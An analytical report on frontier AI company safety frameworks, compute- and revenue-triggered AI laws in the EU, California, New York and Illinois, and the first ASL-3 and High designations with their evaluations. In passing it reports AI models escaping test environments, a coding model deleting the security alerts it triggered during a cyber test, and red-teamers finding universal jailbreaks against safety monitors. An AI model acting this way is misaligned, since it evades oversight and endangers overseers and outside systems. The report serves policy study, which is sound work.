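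These clauses are sensible in one respect, because one company's restraint prevents little harm if a dangerous capability is already freely available. But each company could cite another's weaker safeguards to justify reducing its own. OpenAI's conditions protect best against this because they require the company to remain stricter than its least careful rival.

Each company makes the final decision internally. At OpenAI, an advisory group of employees makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate decides and may act without the group. The board can reverse these decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer also decides what the policy means where it is unintentionally ambiguous. Google DeepMind names only an "appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI author, objects that even the governance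 section added in 2026 does not identify who can block a release.

### Anthropic's first year under its own rules

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its policy and reported four shortfalls. It rewrote the policy at the same time, so the review shows how specific rules worked in practice.

In the simplest shortfall, Anthropic finished its latest model tests three days late, having promised to test every three months. It said the extra time had let its teams get more out of the models and so produce better tests. The new policy clarified how to count the interval and extended it to six months, because the three-month schedule had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. Anthropic kept the separate rule that a fourfold increase in effective compute triggers full tests.

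The test for autonomy was another problem. The 2023 policy listed five placeholder tasks, each meant to take an expert two to eight hours. One was to build a fake copy of Anthropic's service that stole customers' access keys, and another was to add a simple feature to a web-programming tool. A model passed a task by succeeding at least once in ten tries, and crossed the threshold by passing at least half the tasks. Anthropic had since replaced the tasks with a test it considered stronger but had not updated the policy to reflect the change, as the policy arguably required. The 2024 policy removed the ambiguity by not naming any tests. It instead requires Anthropic to make a case, using whatever tests it thinks best, that a model is far enough below each threshold.

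Some tests had also left out basic techniques for bringing out what a model could do, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged it unlikely that this had led to a substantial underestimate, and began tracking such gaps systematically. The 2023 policy had allowed for improvements costing up to 1 per cent of a model's training cost. The new policy requires testers to match the effort they would expect from a realistic attacker, which reflects the actual threat more closely but is harder to verify.

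The last shortfall was that Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety buffer. Its methods could not give a confident estimate, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. The 2024 policy replaced the sixfold figure with informal forecasts of how much a model might improve before the next tests.

Anthropic concluded that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, and nothing in the review suggests that a dangerous model went undetected. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the shortfalls, since outsiders would probably not have noticed a three-day delay. The changes are less reassuring in combination, because a longer interval between tests needs a larger buffer, and Anthropic adopted a longer interval while removing the only fixed figure for the buffer. If a model's capability doubled every four months (an invented rate), it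 could grow about 1.7-fold between tests three months apart, but 2.8-fold between tests six months apart.

The rewrite also required Anthropic to write a report justifying each decision to keep a model under the lower safeguards. About once a year, the company had to commission an outside review of whether it had followed its procedures. The review did not cover whether the company's conclusions about a model were right.

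### Numbers or descriptions

Anthropic's changes fit a broader complaint that companies have replaced numbers with descriptions. Anyone with the results of the 2023 autonomy test could apply its pass mark, but nobody outside Anthropic can apply "sufficiently far" below a threshold in the same way. The difference matters most when a company is under pressure to release a model, because a description is much easier to reinterpret than a score.

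*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the clearer structure of the April 2025 version but called the framework underspecified. It objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally did not state how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz regretted the loss of the low and medium levels. He accepted that they had little practical effect, since every decent model was already at least medium, but thought they had helped people compare models and see how close one was to danger.

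The companies reply, in effect, that the early numbers were more precise than the evidence justified. Anthropic argued that tests fixed in advance can miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also said that the science was not mature enough to support a precise buffer. OpenAI had described the levels in its 2023 framework as speculative. Many of the figures in that framework were never commitments. The sample test results used "X%" as a placeholder, and the best-known figure, a more than twofold saving of an attacker's time, appeared only as an example.

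Even the autonomy test could give different results for the same model. Suppose a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, on average, at each of the five tasks. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten tries at a given task is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, and its chance of passing at least three of the five tasks is about 77 per cent. The model would therefore cross the threshold on most runs of the test but stay below it on nearly a quarter of them.

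The more serious problem was that the test might be measuring the wrong abilities. In 2024 Anthropic decided that the tested abilities did not require ASL-3 safeguards at the threshold level, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that leads to more testing and faster preparation. If the 2023 rule had stood, a model could have triggered an expensive duty, and perhaps a pause, for a capability that the company no longer considered dangerous enough to justify either.

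The reply is persuasive about particular numbers but does not show that descriptions are better. A company can openly correct a poor number, and Anthropic could have done so by publishing a new list of tasks with a new pass mark. Both Anthropic's and OpenAI's rewritten frameworks also still include figures for automated research. Anthropic, for example, estimates that fitting two years of progress into one would mean a roughly 1,000-fold increase in effective compute. That estimate depends partly on an informal guess that improvements made after initial training contribute a factor of three each year. If the true factor were two, the same calculation would give an increase of about 550-fold.

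The companies also still use numbers in their internal procedures. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are test scores at which a model may have reached High or Critical. Google DeepMind has "alert thresholds" that prompt a closer look. Neither framework gives the scores, and OpenAI's final decision also depends on "holistic judgment". There are good reasons to keep the questions in a bioweapons test secret, but a company could publish the threshold score, or give it to an outside body before testing, without revealing them.

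## 2023 to 2026: laws triggered by computing power and revenue

Words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" cause more trouble in a statute than in a company policy, because a regulator must know which developers a law covers before anyone argues about test results. Lawmakers in Washington, Brussels and three US states therefore started with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

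Developers can forecast training compute because they reserve chips and electricity months before a large training run. According to the recitals of the EU's AI Act, which explain its provisions, this is why a developer can notify the authorities before training ends. Compute is also less open to dispute than the result of a capability test, since two engineers with the same records should calculate similar totals.

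### One number, from an executive order to state law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected its weights and what their safety tests had found. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which was an early attempt to account for danger as well as size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

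California lawmakers reused the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, combined it with a training cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which imposes lighter duties but keeps the same threshold and repeats the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations". New York and Illinois then copied the definition.

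The EU set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated in 2024 that the compute used for leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in about a year and a half, so the gap between the thresholds need not reflect a large disagreement about danger.

### Counting the operations

A standard estimate for language models needs only two figures:

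training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

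6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is 3.6 times the EU threshold and a little over a third of California's. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, is a close real example. It has 405 billion parameters and, by Meta's figure, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train.

For a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula should include only those parameters, because the rest add no computation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using 37 billion in the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24, about a third of the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion would wrongly give 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

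Further training adds to the total under all four laws. Fine-tuning the 400-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens adds only 2.4 × 10^23 operations, less than 1 per cent. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones, can add much more. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes the usual six. If the developer puts 25 trillion tokens through this process, a deliberately large number, generation adds 2 × 10^25 and learning adds 6 × 10^25. This brings the total to 1.16 × 10^26, above California's threshold. If the developer counted only the learning, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25, below the threshold. The text of SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes computing for reinforcement learning. The most natural reading is that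 this covers both steps, though the text is not explicit.

Coverage also depends on who does the extra training. Under SB 53, a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. A start-up that uses little compute to adapt somebody else's frontier model is probably not covered, but the total is supposed to include the original training run, which leaves some room for argument. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations in this example.

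Distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one, is harder to handle. Suppose a model with 30 billion parameters trains on 12 trillion tokens generated by the 400-billion-parameter model. The training takes only 2.2 × 10^24 operations, but generating the text took 9.6 × 10^24. The EU's recitals count the generation of synthetic data, so the total is about 1.2 × 10^25, which puts the small model over the EU threshold. With a tenth as much text, it would be far below the threshold even if the synthetic data were counted. JD Supra, a legal news site, noted that SB 53 has no explicit clause on distillation, whereas New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. New York's amended definition no longer mentions them.

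None of the laws counts the computing a model uses to answer questions. If the model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers instead of 500, each answer takes a hundred times as much computing, and its answers to hard problems may be much better, but its training total is still 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

### A presumption in Europe

Under EU law, the test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. The duty can therefore begin before training starts, if the provider's plans already show a total above the threshold.

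When it notifies the Commission, a provider may argue that its model's specific characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it poses no systemic risk. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, as it did under Anthropic's 2025 policy, but here an outside body, the Commission, can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

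The Commission may also change the threshold without a new act of parliament. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. These criteria are sensible and favour compute over most of the alternatives.

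### The revenue condition in three states

In California, a company that crosses the compute threshold is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and most of the serious duties apply to it.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments to the transparency report, publish a safety framework, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal* use. The internal-use summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer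 chooses. This requirement partly fills a gap in the companies' own frameworks, many of whose duties begin only at release.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation now costs at most $1 million (previously $10 million), and a later one at most $3 million (previously $30 million).

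The amended text, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is still stricter than California's law in some ways. From 1 January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts, and pay a share of the regulator's costs, to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that registration was already open in November 2026. The filing requirement resembles a permit in form, but the developer does not have to show that its model is safe.

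Illinois enacted its law, SB 315, in July 2026, becoming the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the disclosure statement from January 2027 and the framework and audit from January 2028.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
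|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Training compute | More than 10^25 (presumption) | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Revenue condition for the fuller duties | None | More than $500 million in the previous year | More than $500 million in the previous year | More than $500 million in the previous year |
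| Filing or publication | Notice to the Commission within two weeks | Transparency report by release; framework for large developers | As California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | As California, plus a yearly disclosure statement |
| Report of a serious incident | Without undue delay | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | No | Yes |
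| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In the incident row, California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, while New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadlines can start once a developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief that one has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require disclosure to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

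The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent cases in which AI models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Under all three state laws, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer would usually not have to report a model that broke into another company's server and copied its files, unless the model also deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, or the damage exceeded $1 billion. The same applies if a spy steals a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt. The whistleblower chapter of SB 53, however, has a wider definition that includes a theft of weights that damages property.

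A company's revenue indicates fairly well whether it can afford lawyers and safety staff, but it is a poor measure of what its models can do. A laboratory that spends $2 billion of investors' money on a frontier model and sells nothing would have counted as a large developer under New York's original test, but does not under any current state law. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating companies instead of individual models, with spending on AI research as one possible trigger, which would cover such a laboratory.

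The revenue test can also take effect months after a model is trained. Suppose a company has revenue of $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027, and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in March 2027. It becomes a large developer only on 1 January 2028, and its first Illinois audit is due at least 90 days later. Before 2028 it must file transparency and incident reports, but the civil penalties in California and New York for failing to file them apply only to large developers.

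### How many models, and is compute the right measure?

By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models, from 12 developers, that it believed had crossed the EU threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations used in training. Far fewer had crossed the American threshold of 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will be above the EU threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above the American one (90 per cent intervals). It also forecasts that the number of new models above each threshold will grow every year.

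These are counts of models, and the number of regulated companies is much smaller. Still, a fixed threshold meant for a handful of exceptional systems will eventually cover ordinary ones. Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Under this threshold, their median forecast was a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. However, a developer could no longer be sure before training whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on how much compute its rivals had used, which they often keep secret. A regulator could avoid this problem by announcing a new fixed threshold each year.

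The other objection is that compute is becoming a worse guide to ability. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years, and a developer could reach it without triggering any state law. A company's best model is also no longer reliably the one trained with the most compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a rapid shift of computing from training to use could derail regulation by training compute.

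The laws do count compute used for reinforcement learning, since it happens during training. The objections also matter less where compute only decides who has to file paperwork. If a harmless model crosses California's threshold, its developer has to publish a report it could mostly copy from existing documentation. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious error, and only the EU has a way to deal with it, because the Commission can designate such a model individually. California's legislature left the problem for later, acknowledging in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need more legislation.

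### When a company's own words become law

SB 53 uses computing power and revenue to determine which developers it covers, but it leaves large developers to choose their models' safeguards in their own frameworks. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. One is how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The state sets no tiers or safeguards itself, but the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if a company fails to comply with its framework. A promise that was voluntary in 2025 thus became enforceable in 2026, and a complaint that year about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex depended on such a promise.

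This gives a company a reason to make weaker or vaguer promises. Suppose company A writes that it will not release a model scoring above 60 per cent on a named biology test until outside experts have tried and failed to break its safeguards. Company B writes that it will apply appropriate safeguards to models it judges to increase biological risk significantly. Both then release models that score 65 per cent, with the same untested safeguards. Company A has plainly broken the law. To win against company B, the attorney general would have to show that the company did not believe its own stated judgement of the risk, or that its safeguards were not "appropriate", a term its framework never defined.

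The rules on changing a framework add to the problem because they do not require advance notice. A developer must publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it, so company A could drop its 60 per cent rule on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the change at the end of the month. The release would not break the framework then in force, though the company would have to avoid misleading statements about its compliance in the meantime and might well face public criticism.

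The strength of the incentive depends partly on the penalty. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and trivial for the largest developers. They may care more about an official finding that they broke a safety promise, which could count against them with customers, courts and insurers.

The laws put some limits on vagueness. A framework that hardly describes a required subject may not be a "compliant document", and failing to publish one carries the same penalty. New York requires slightly more than California. New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. New York's regulator can also write further rules on reporting and publication. In Illinois, the auditor must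 get access to unredacted information and report material deviations from the law's requirements, which include compliance with the framework. The developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. An audit of company A would be informative. At company B, an auditor could check whether somebody had made and recorded a judgement, but would have little basis for saying it was wrong.

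The argument for letting companies write their own thresholds is that thresholds written by the state would be worse, or at least more out of date. AEI calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how lawmakers may entrench bad policies if they act early but leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. According to the paper, SB 53 lets companies design their own practices because they hold much of the expertise, and their disclosures are meant to provide evidence for later laws. California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks must be as it puts the law into effect.

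The companies' own record partly supports this argument. Anthropic decided within about a year that its first autonomy test did not justify the safeguards attached to it, and OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework after 16 months. If California had copied either the test or the persuasion category into a statute in 2023, it would have needed new legislation to correct the law.

This is a reason not to put test scores in a statute, but it does not justify letting developers leave them out of their frameworks. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies that sign the safety chapter agree to define risk tiers by capability, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company still chooses the tiers and can revise them as the science improves. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a provider that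 does not sign must still show the Commission another way of meeting its duties. California could ask for the same without setting any thresholds itself. The state report behind the Governor of California's November 2026 announcement goes further, recommending that the state set baseline standards.

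## May 2025 to February 2026: the first thresholds treated as crossed

Anthropic's safety framework had been in force for 20 months, and OpenAI's for 19, when each company first moved a model into a stricter tier. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because of the danger of biological and similar weapons. OpenAI treated a system as High in biology in July 2025, and another as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Each time, the company said it lacked definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold and was applying the safeguards as a precaution.

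### Claude Opus 4 and the first ASL-3 safeguards

The threshold was CBRN-3, which concerns help for people with only basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic's previous top model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had stayed far enough below it to need only ASL-2. But that model had improved on some of the tests, and according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to prepare the stricter safeguards for its next top model, even if that model had not been shown to need them. This removed most of the delay between a worrying test result and working safeguards. Anthropic also wanted practice in running them.

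The most direct evidence came from a trial that Anthropic described in the system card (the safety document published with a model). Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25 per cent for the internet-only group, 42 per cent for the group with Claude Sonnet 4 (a smaller model released at the same time), and 63 per cent for the group with Opus 4.

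Opus 4 had therefore multiplied the average score by 2.53. Anthropic's analysis put acceptable risk at a factor of 2.8 or less and significant additional risk at 5 or more, so the result was within the acceptable range. But the groups were small, which made the result imprecise. If the internet group had averaged 22 per cent instead of 25, the factor would have been about 2.9. Anthropic judged the result too close to the 2.8 limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

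Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for Epoch AI, pointed out that the upper line, at five times the control group's 25 per cent, came to 125 per cent. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, but if the maximum was 100 per cent, no model could have reached the upper line against that control group. In that case, the trial could not have shown that a model was dangerous, though it could still have cleared one.

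Other tests gave mixed results. On two long, multi-step biology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50 per cent as ruling the threshold out and a score above 80 per cent as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83 per cent on one and 72 per cent on the other. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of the warning level of 27, and did slightly worse than its predecessor. Deloitte specialists who questioned the model over three days saw substantially more risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon, but also critical errors that would have caused many real attackers to fail.

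Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 64 per cent on the two long tasks, which also put it in the undecided range, but Anthropic released it under ASL-2. An unclear result on one test did not automatically trigger the stricter safeguards, because Anthropic looked at all the results together and decided which model's results were worrying enough to require them.

The main safeguards against misuse were classifiers, separate AI models that check users' messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of harmful material. At first they covered only biological weapons. An attacker would need help with many steps over a long time, so the classifiers were mainly meant to stop "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's defences. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks and exempted some vetted customers from certain blocks.

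Anthropic listed more than 100 security controls for the weights, including a rule that two people must authorise access. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A large model's weights take up so much storage that stealing them over a slow connection might take long enough for somebody to notice.

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards did not cover every user. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that from May 2025 to April 2026 the blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. Anthropic itself disclosed that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges. The gap is not evidence that anybody misused a model, but it means that the public record of a model "under ASL-3" was incomplete for 11 months.

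### OpenAI's first High classifications

The first system OpenAI treated as High in biology was ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, released in July 2025. OpenAI's test for High is whether a system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent met this test and was acting as a precaution. The safeguards included a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and a slower model then decides whether the user may see the answer.

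OpenAI has treated GPT-5 and its successors the same way, on evidence that is no more conclusive. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the model scored above the typical expert's 22 per cent on virology problems but below the median expert on questions about faulty laboratory procedures. On a third test it scored 77 per cent, against an expert consensus score of 80 per cent.

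The model refused every question in a fourth set. OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score. This is sensible because a refusal can hide an ability, but it means a High rating can rest partly on questions the model did not answer.

In the same November document, OpenAI said it expected models to reach High in cybersecurity "in the near future". Eleven weeks later, on 5 February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, and treated it as High. OpenAI had looked at past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each needed three skills: finding advanced flaws, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do it at scale. It assigned a test to each skill and set a pass mark. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) records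 that the model was the first to pass all three tests.

The model improved most clearly at running whole attacks, completing 12 of 15 scenarios in a simulated network, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. A scenario counted as complete if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. That is a low bar for reliability, but a reasonable one for assessing danger because an attacker can also try again. In one scenario, the model found a key in a log file, used it to delete the security alerts it had set off, and then finished the task, a route OpenAI had not planned for.

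The evidence on consistency was much thinner. GPT-5.2-Codex had missed the High tier because it was not consistent enough, but on the test that OpenAI associates with consistency it scored 87 per cent, against 90 per cent for the newer model. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, or 102 attempts, so the difference is about three attempts. OpenAI did not publish the pass mark and may have had other evidence. If that test decided the matter, chance could easily have put the older model in the higher tier or kept the newer one out.

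OpenAI also stressed that passing all three tests was necessary for High but not sufficient. The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model solved none of the problems in a harder set run by Irregular, an outside security company. OpenAI therefore said only that it could not rule out a High capability.

The resulting safeguards resembled those for biology, with refusal training, a two-stage monitor and the power to suspend accounts. Because security professionals need many of the same skills as attackers, OpenAI also set up a programme that gives verified users wider access. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that the company delayed full access through its programming interface, which would have let customers automate the model at scale.

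Testers who spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitor found six complete universal jailbreaks, and Britain's AI Security Institute developed one in about 10 hours. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable because jailbreaks were hard to find and it expected to detect and fix them.

### A change in who has to prove what

The three decisions put the burden of proof on the company, whereas authorities enforcing a speed limit must show that a driver exceeded it. To release a model without the stricter safeguards, a company had to be able to show that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic had written this default into its policy, while OpenAI described it as a precaution.

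Suppose that after all its tests a company thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its model has crossed a threshold. If the duty begins only when the company is 95 per cent sure that the model has crossed, the company doesn't have to act yet, but if the duty applies unless the company is 95 per cent sure that the model has *not* crossed, it must add the safeguards at once. Under the cost rule given earlier (act when the probability exceeds the cost of the duty divided by the harm it prevents), 30 per cent is enough whenever the harm is more than about 3.3 times the cost. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the precaution seems justified.

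The reversal also gives companies more reason to develop better tests, because weak tests bring a duty forward when a company must prove safety to avoid it, whereas they postpone a duty that begins only once the company proves danger. The reversal also lets a company release a model without first settling a scientific question that might take a year.

The direct burden falls on the company and its legitimate users. Anthropic's classifiers need extra computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. OpenAI tested its cybersecurity monitor on deliberately difficult examples, and only 24 per cent of the answers it flagged belonged in the restricted categories. Ordinary traffic contains fewer hard cases, so a typical programmer wouldn't see this rate, but a security researcher could encounter false alarms fairly often.

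A less visible drawback is that the label carries less information. "High" could now mean that a model is dangerous, or that its maker's tests are too easy to show whether it is. Once the safeguards are running, a company also has less reason to find out which. Anthropic reserved the right to remove ASL-3 from Opus 4 if further study put the model below the threshold. Nine months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still listed Claude Opus 4.6, a successor, under ASL-3 and rated the risk of the company's models helping people make known types of chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". That rating takes the safeguards into account, so it doesn't show whether the model needed them.

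The drawback that mattered most to Anthropic was political. It had hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act too. In a February 2026 post on its revised policy, Anthropic admitted that this had mostly not happened, because its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case for taking multilateral action". A company can reasonably spend its own money to guard against a 30 per cent chance of danger, but it will find it much harder to persuade a legislature or a competitor to do the same, especially while admitting that it doesn't know whether the danger exists.

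Precaution also depends on affordable safeguards. Anthropic found that it could put ASL-3 in place at reasonable cost, but doubted that this would hold for higher levels, some of which might need protection against the most capable state attackers. If no company can build a safeguard alone, "we cannot rule it out" becomes a reason to stop work, and a company will look much harder at whether the threshold applies.

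### The "zone of ambiguity" in biology

Anthropic called its difficulty a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high.

The reason is that a low score on these tests is much better evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous. A model that cannot answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory, but one that answers them very well may still be of little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask, can't recognise a wrong answer and has never handled the equipment. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a METR post (2026) by a researcher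 on the laboratory trial, but nobody knew how much it would help a novice.

Ho and Berg reached a similar view in June 2025 after reviewing the biology tests of eight AI companies. They found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, and noted that the tests barely covered physical obstacles such as manual skill and access to a laboratory. They still considered Anthropic's precaution largely justified because the tests could not rule out the danger. Critics could therefore be right that the ASL-3 decision was unproven even if it was prudent, as its supporters said.

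### A trial in a real laboratory

The obvious test was to put beginners in a laboratory and see whether a model helped them. Anthropic had tried this in 2024 with eight people and found no benefit, although everyone did surprisingly well, with or without a model. Anthropic said in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it was co-sponsoring a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, together with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics.

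Active Site, a research non-profit, ran that study from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that used safer materials to stand in for parts of a more dangerous procedure. They had 39 four-hour sessions, a fully equipped laboratory and no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

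The main measure, fixed in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The largest was 69 per cent against 55. People with models also got further through the steps of most tasks, even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in an analysis designed after the trial, and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a modest reduction in the chance of success to a substantial increase.

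So few people finished that the main comparison was unlikely to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of success only about 36 per cent of the time. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can change the result.

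The trial did weaken the case for a very large effect. Anthropic had treated a factor of up to 2.8 as acceptable in its written-plan trial, and the top of the laboratory range is just below that. The comparison is rough, because writing a plan is different from doing laboratory work, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their estimate as a worst case. Their participants had only four hours of training in using models, 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. A more skilled or determined user might have got much more out of the same software. But the participants did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory, which would stop many real attackers.

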